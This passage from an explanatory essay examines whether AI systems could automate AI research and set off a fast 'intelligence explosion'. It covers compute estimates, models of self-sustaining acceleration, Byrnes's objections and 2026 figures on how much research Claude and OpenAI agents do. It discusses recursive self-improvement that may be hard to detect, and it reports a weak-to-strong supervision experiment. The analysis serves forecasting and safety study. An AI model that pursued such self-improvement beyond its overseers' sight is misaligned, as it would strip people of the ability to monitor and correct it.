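| 10^23 | 200 times | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 × 10^22 | 1,000 times | 3.6 | 12.0 |

The spare computation would produce a very able system at the lower rate of return, though not one better than the best humans, and a superhuman system in every row at the higher rate. Developers may have much more computation now. If training runs had grown 3.75-fold a year since 2022, the largest in 2026 would use about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, which would add another 2.8 standard deviations at the lower rate. Actual growth may have been much slower, since Epoch AI has noted recent progress without much growth in training computation.

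The comparison could fail in several ways. An operation at a synapse may not correspond to one on a chip, and chips are poorly suited to communication as dense as the brain's. The lifetime total also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and researchers might need far more computation if they had to repeat some of that search. Greenblatt expects the first working version of a new method to be much less efficient than the brain. If so, the computation used to train GPT-4 might not have been enough to train it.

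The hardware would be more useful for running many copies. A cluster that could train GPT-4 in 100 days performs about 2.3 × 10^18 operations per second. By the synapse estimate, that is enough to run between 2,300 and 23,000 brains at human speed.

### Superhuman output without better ideas

Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate AI research, a company will be able to run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Together they would do the work of a million such researchers. To estimate the speed, he multiplies factors of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for coordinating better, and 2 for switching between faster and slower models, then rounds the result from 60 down to 50.

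No individual copy would have better ideas than the best human, but together they could produce more than any human organisation. Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. A theoretical problem that would take one person 50 years could take a year, while hiring 50 people might not help at all. Thinking 50 times faster wouldn't make all research 50 times faster, however, because some of it consists of waiting for experiments. If a fraction w of a project's time is waiting that no one can shorten, and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

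overall speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 10% of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking 50 times faster makes the project about 8.5 times faster, and thinking 200 times faster makes it only about 9.6 times faster. Human-level AI could therefore be enormously productive in mathematics or programming but much less so in a field that depends on slow physical experiments.

Greater skill can also bring diminishing returns. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Greenblatt thinks AI research is different, since the best researchers seem to achieve much more than typical ones. But he says nobody knows whether that pattern continues far beyond the human range.

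### Skills that reach human level at different times

Language models have also been crossing the range of human ability. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses people's scores on technical and scientific tests to place groups of people on the kind of scale on which Epoch AI ranks models.

| Group | Position on the scale | When leading models reached it |
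|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, the best performers are as far above ordinary experts as those experts are above the average person. This supports Hofstadter's picture of the human range more than Yudkowsky's, but AI would still cross the whole range in only about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess. The top row is especially uncertain because it relies on two human scores. The forecast may already be too slow for mathematics, if OpenAI is right that its models have solved long-standing open problems.

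The order also depends on which tests are included. The analysis leaves out eight tests that are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI. When the researchers included them, the average person ranked above the experts. They attribute this partly to missing data, since average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones, and partly to using one scale for skills that AI and people acquire in different orders. Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises the more basic problem that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can be ranked on a single scale.

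*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has overtaken human experts on many well-defined tasks, while people keep decisive advantages in learning from few examples, handling truly new problems and staying reliable over long periods. Different AI skills therefore enter and leave the human range at different times. AI may be far superhuman at programming while still worse than an ordinary researcher at choosing which experiment to run. If a job requires both, the weaker skill can limit the system's progress however strong the other is. An advance that fixed only the weaker skill could then suddenly expand what the system can do, because its other skills would already be superhuman.

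## Whether AI systems could find the missing method themselves

A language model that programs superbly but lacks some other skill might help find a learning method that would provide that skill. Many people who expect a lot from scale are thinking of this approach. If it works, both explanations of today's failures could be correct, because language models could have a flaw that scale alone can't fix, while scaling could still produce models that do the research needed to fix it.

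In that case the flaw might cause only a short delay. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives a median wait of nine years for an advance as important as the transformer. If AI systems made the search ten times faster, the wait would shrink to about eleven months, and the same systems could then start improving the new method. But the speedup has to apply to finding the idea as well as testing it. If half of the nine years is spent waiting for somebody to have the right idea, and AI speeds up only the programming and testing, the wait would still be about five years.

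*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible outcomes. AI agents might keep raising benchmark scores without producing a breakthrough that lets models learn efficiently in new environments. Or an agent trying only to raise a score might come across an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model's weights during use. Progress could then spread quickly from narrow skills to broad ones.

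### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes doesn't expect language models to find the missing method. In *Foom & Doom 1* he groups them with Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Such tools save researchers time, but people still come up with the ideas.

Two of his other claims make this reply harder to defend. He thinks researchers will reach human-level AI by experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, and that one gaming chip will be enough to train the finished system. AI agents could run enormous numbers of experiments that small, so a shortage of chips couldn't stop them from finding the method. The reply therefore holds only if they are unable to think of it.

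Byrnes's argument about fixed weights is a reason to think AI systems can't find the missing method themselves, though nobody has tested the argument properly. Another reason is that if the method looks useless until it is almost complete, as Byrnes pictures it, an automated search would have no improving score to guide it. But human researchers would have the same problem, and he guesses that the method will probably arrive within 5 to 25 years.

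### When research speeds itself up

AI that can do research won't necessarily make progress accelerate. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement in AI has to add enough to the research effort to make up for this. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In their model, this happens if:

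return to research × extra research effort per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1

The points are those of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the past relation between computation and index scores that a 1% improvement in the efficiency of algorithms adds 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, 0.065 points would make it 1% more productive. They set the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%, at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The more productive research would therefore improve efficiency by another 1%, just enough to maintain the pace.

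So 15% per point is the threshold, and they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model whose effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, comes to a factor of four. (Compounded in the same way, the threshold is nearer 17%.)

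The table compares this estimate with an invented figure of 20%. It assumes that staff and chips stay fixed and that progress is proportional to research effort. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

| | 9% per point | 20% per point |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort after efficiency doubles | 1.5 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| Effort needed to keep the same pace | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
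| Time for the first doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time for the second doubling | 1.35 years | 0.88 years |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 3.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Total for five doublings | 10 years | 3.9 years |

At 9%, AI still helps, but progress slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips. At 20%, each doubling takes 12% less time than the one before, so any number of doublings would fit into a little over eight years, though in reality something needed for progress would run out first.

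The 9% could be much too high or much too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI speeds up labour at Anthropic about 1.55 times, which would make the figure less than 3% per point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, cites research showing that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

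However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy above the threshold, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper Basil Halperin also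 co-wrote, because that estimate covers only today's partial automation and leaves out the economic feedback, while the simulation starts from full automation of software research. If software research includes inventing new learning methods, the simulation assumes the ability that Byrnes denies.

### Why more researchers might not be enough

The formula treats research effort as one quantity, but AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory can spend 10^26 operations on experiments. If testing an idea takes a training run of 10^18 operations, the laboratory can test 100 million ideas, and extra researchers will be useful. If each test takes 10^24 operations, it can test only 100, and thousands of extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

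Some evidence suggests that chips are already scarcer than ideas to test. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Nobody knows how well extra researchers could make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from past data.

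Large tests matter most if the best ideas look unimpressive in small ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) argues that the best ideas usually do. His team at the University of Chicago reviewed improvements to language models since about 2017 and divided them into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of computation to help. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it became important only as models grew.

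The team then tested some improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of 3.5. Josephson estimates a gain of 10 to 50 or more from the improvements that need a lot of computation, and suggests that these account for perhaps 99% of the total improvement.

His main example of progress without more chips is DeepSeek-V3. American export controls limited the Chinese company's access to the best hardware, and the model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours, 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention, and lower-precision arithmetic. Better algorithms can therefore make up for a large shortage of chips. But Josephson observes that the most valuable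 of these techniques work best at large scale, so a laboratory with very few chips might not have discovered how good they were. The comparison also leaves out any chip time DeepSeek used for experiments before the final run.

Tom Davidson, the simulation study's lead author, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, although fewer research groups can now afford the largest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of the best chips, which would have been an enormous number a few years ago.

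Josephson's division between improvements that need a lot of computation and those that don't looks too sharp for the transformer, the most important case. He puts it in the first group, but Gundlach and colleagues found it several times more efficient than the LSTM even in small training runs. An AI researcher with a modest budget could have noticed that advantage without learning how large it would become. Josephson also tested only one small model and measured only prediction error, so his results provide no evidence about reinforcement learning.

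Forethought shows that this history can count for or against a *software intelligence explosion*, a very fast rise in ability from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. It reports projections by Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025 when training runs grew at their actual rate, but only 155 times more efficient when every run was held at 10^18 operations. At that fixed size, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain comes from the transformer. If the future resembles the past, AI systems doing research without new chips will progress more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

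But the future may not resemble the past, because each increase in scale could make previously worthless ideas valuable. An intelligence explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations might draw on many algorithms that nobody can usefully test at 10^27. Larger experiments also make a good idea's advantage more obvious, so recognising it takes less judgement, the skill that models currently lack. Forethought thinks there is probably more room for better algorithms at larger scales, but is uncertain.

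The case for slower progress rests on measurements, though only of small models. The arguments for faster progress are mainly reasons why those measurements may not apply, so they widen the range of plausible outcomes more than they change the best guess. If they are right, AI researchers would probably be most useful just after their company had built much larger data centres, when few people had yet explored what works on them.

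### What AI systems did at the laboratories in 2026

Anthropic has begun to publish an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, which would mean identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, and testing and deploying a solution without people.

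Anthropic worked out the 26% figure from internal messages and other records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before measures pace more directly but covers only well-defined tasks.

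In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many people they could replace.

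The agents still depend on people, according to OpenAI's other figures. Over the preceding six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. That may understate their contribution, since an important decision can take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

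Claude does best when somebody else has defined success. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster without failing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Gains like that may soon stop mattering. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could cause spurts of progress that then fade. If the cost of training had two equal parts and AI made one of them 100 times cheaper, the total would fall by only about half, and further savings on that part would barely reduce it.

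Anthropic also tested judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a wrong decision, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview proposed a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The improvement is more interesting than the absolute figure, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had been wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

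Outsiders can check little of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release, and an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Improving known methods and inventing new ones

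Nearly all of these measurements concern faster work on problems people have already chosen. They are evidence that AI is speeding up progress within the current approach, but only weak evidence that it could invent a different learning method.

The project closest to independent research in Anthropic's evidence tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model would score 0% if it only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had a clear score to improve, which anyone developing Byrnes's method would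 lack until late in the process.

A further rise in Anthropic's index wouldn't refute Byrnes, because a very good tool could also do 90% of the work. A much stronger challenge would be a model that proposed a learning method nobody had suggested, kept working on it while it still performed worse than existing methods, and developed it until other researchers could confirm that it was better.

A laboratory could run a more controlled test by training a model only on text from before the transformer's invention in 2017, giving it the computing power of that time, and asking it to design something better than an LSTM. If the model arrived at the transformer or an equally good network without hints, Byrnes's comparison with software libraries would be hard to defend. But the laboratory would have to remove every trace of later research from the training text, and might not have enough older text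 to train a model as capable as today's.
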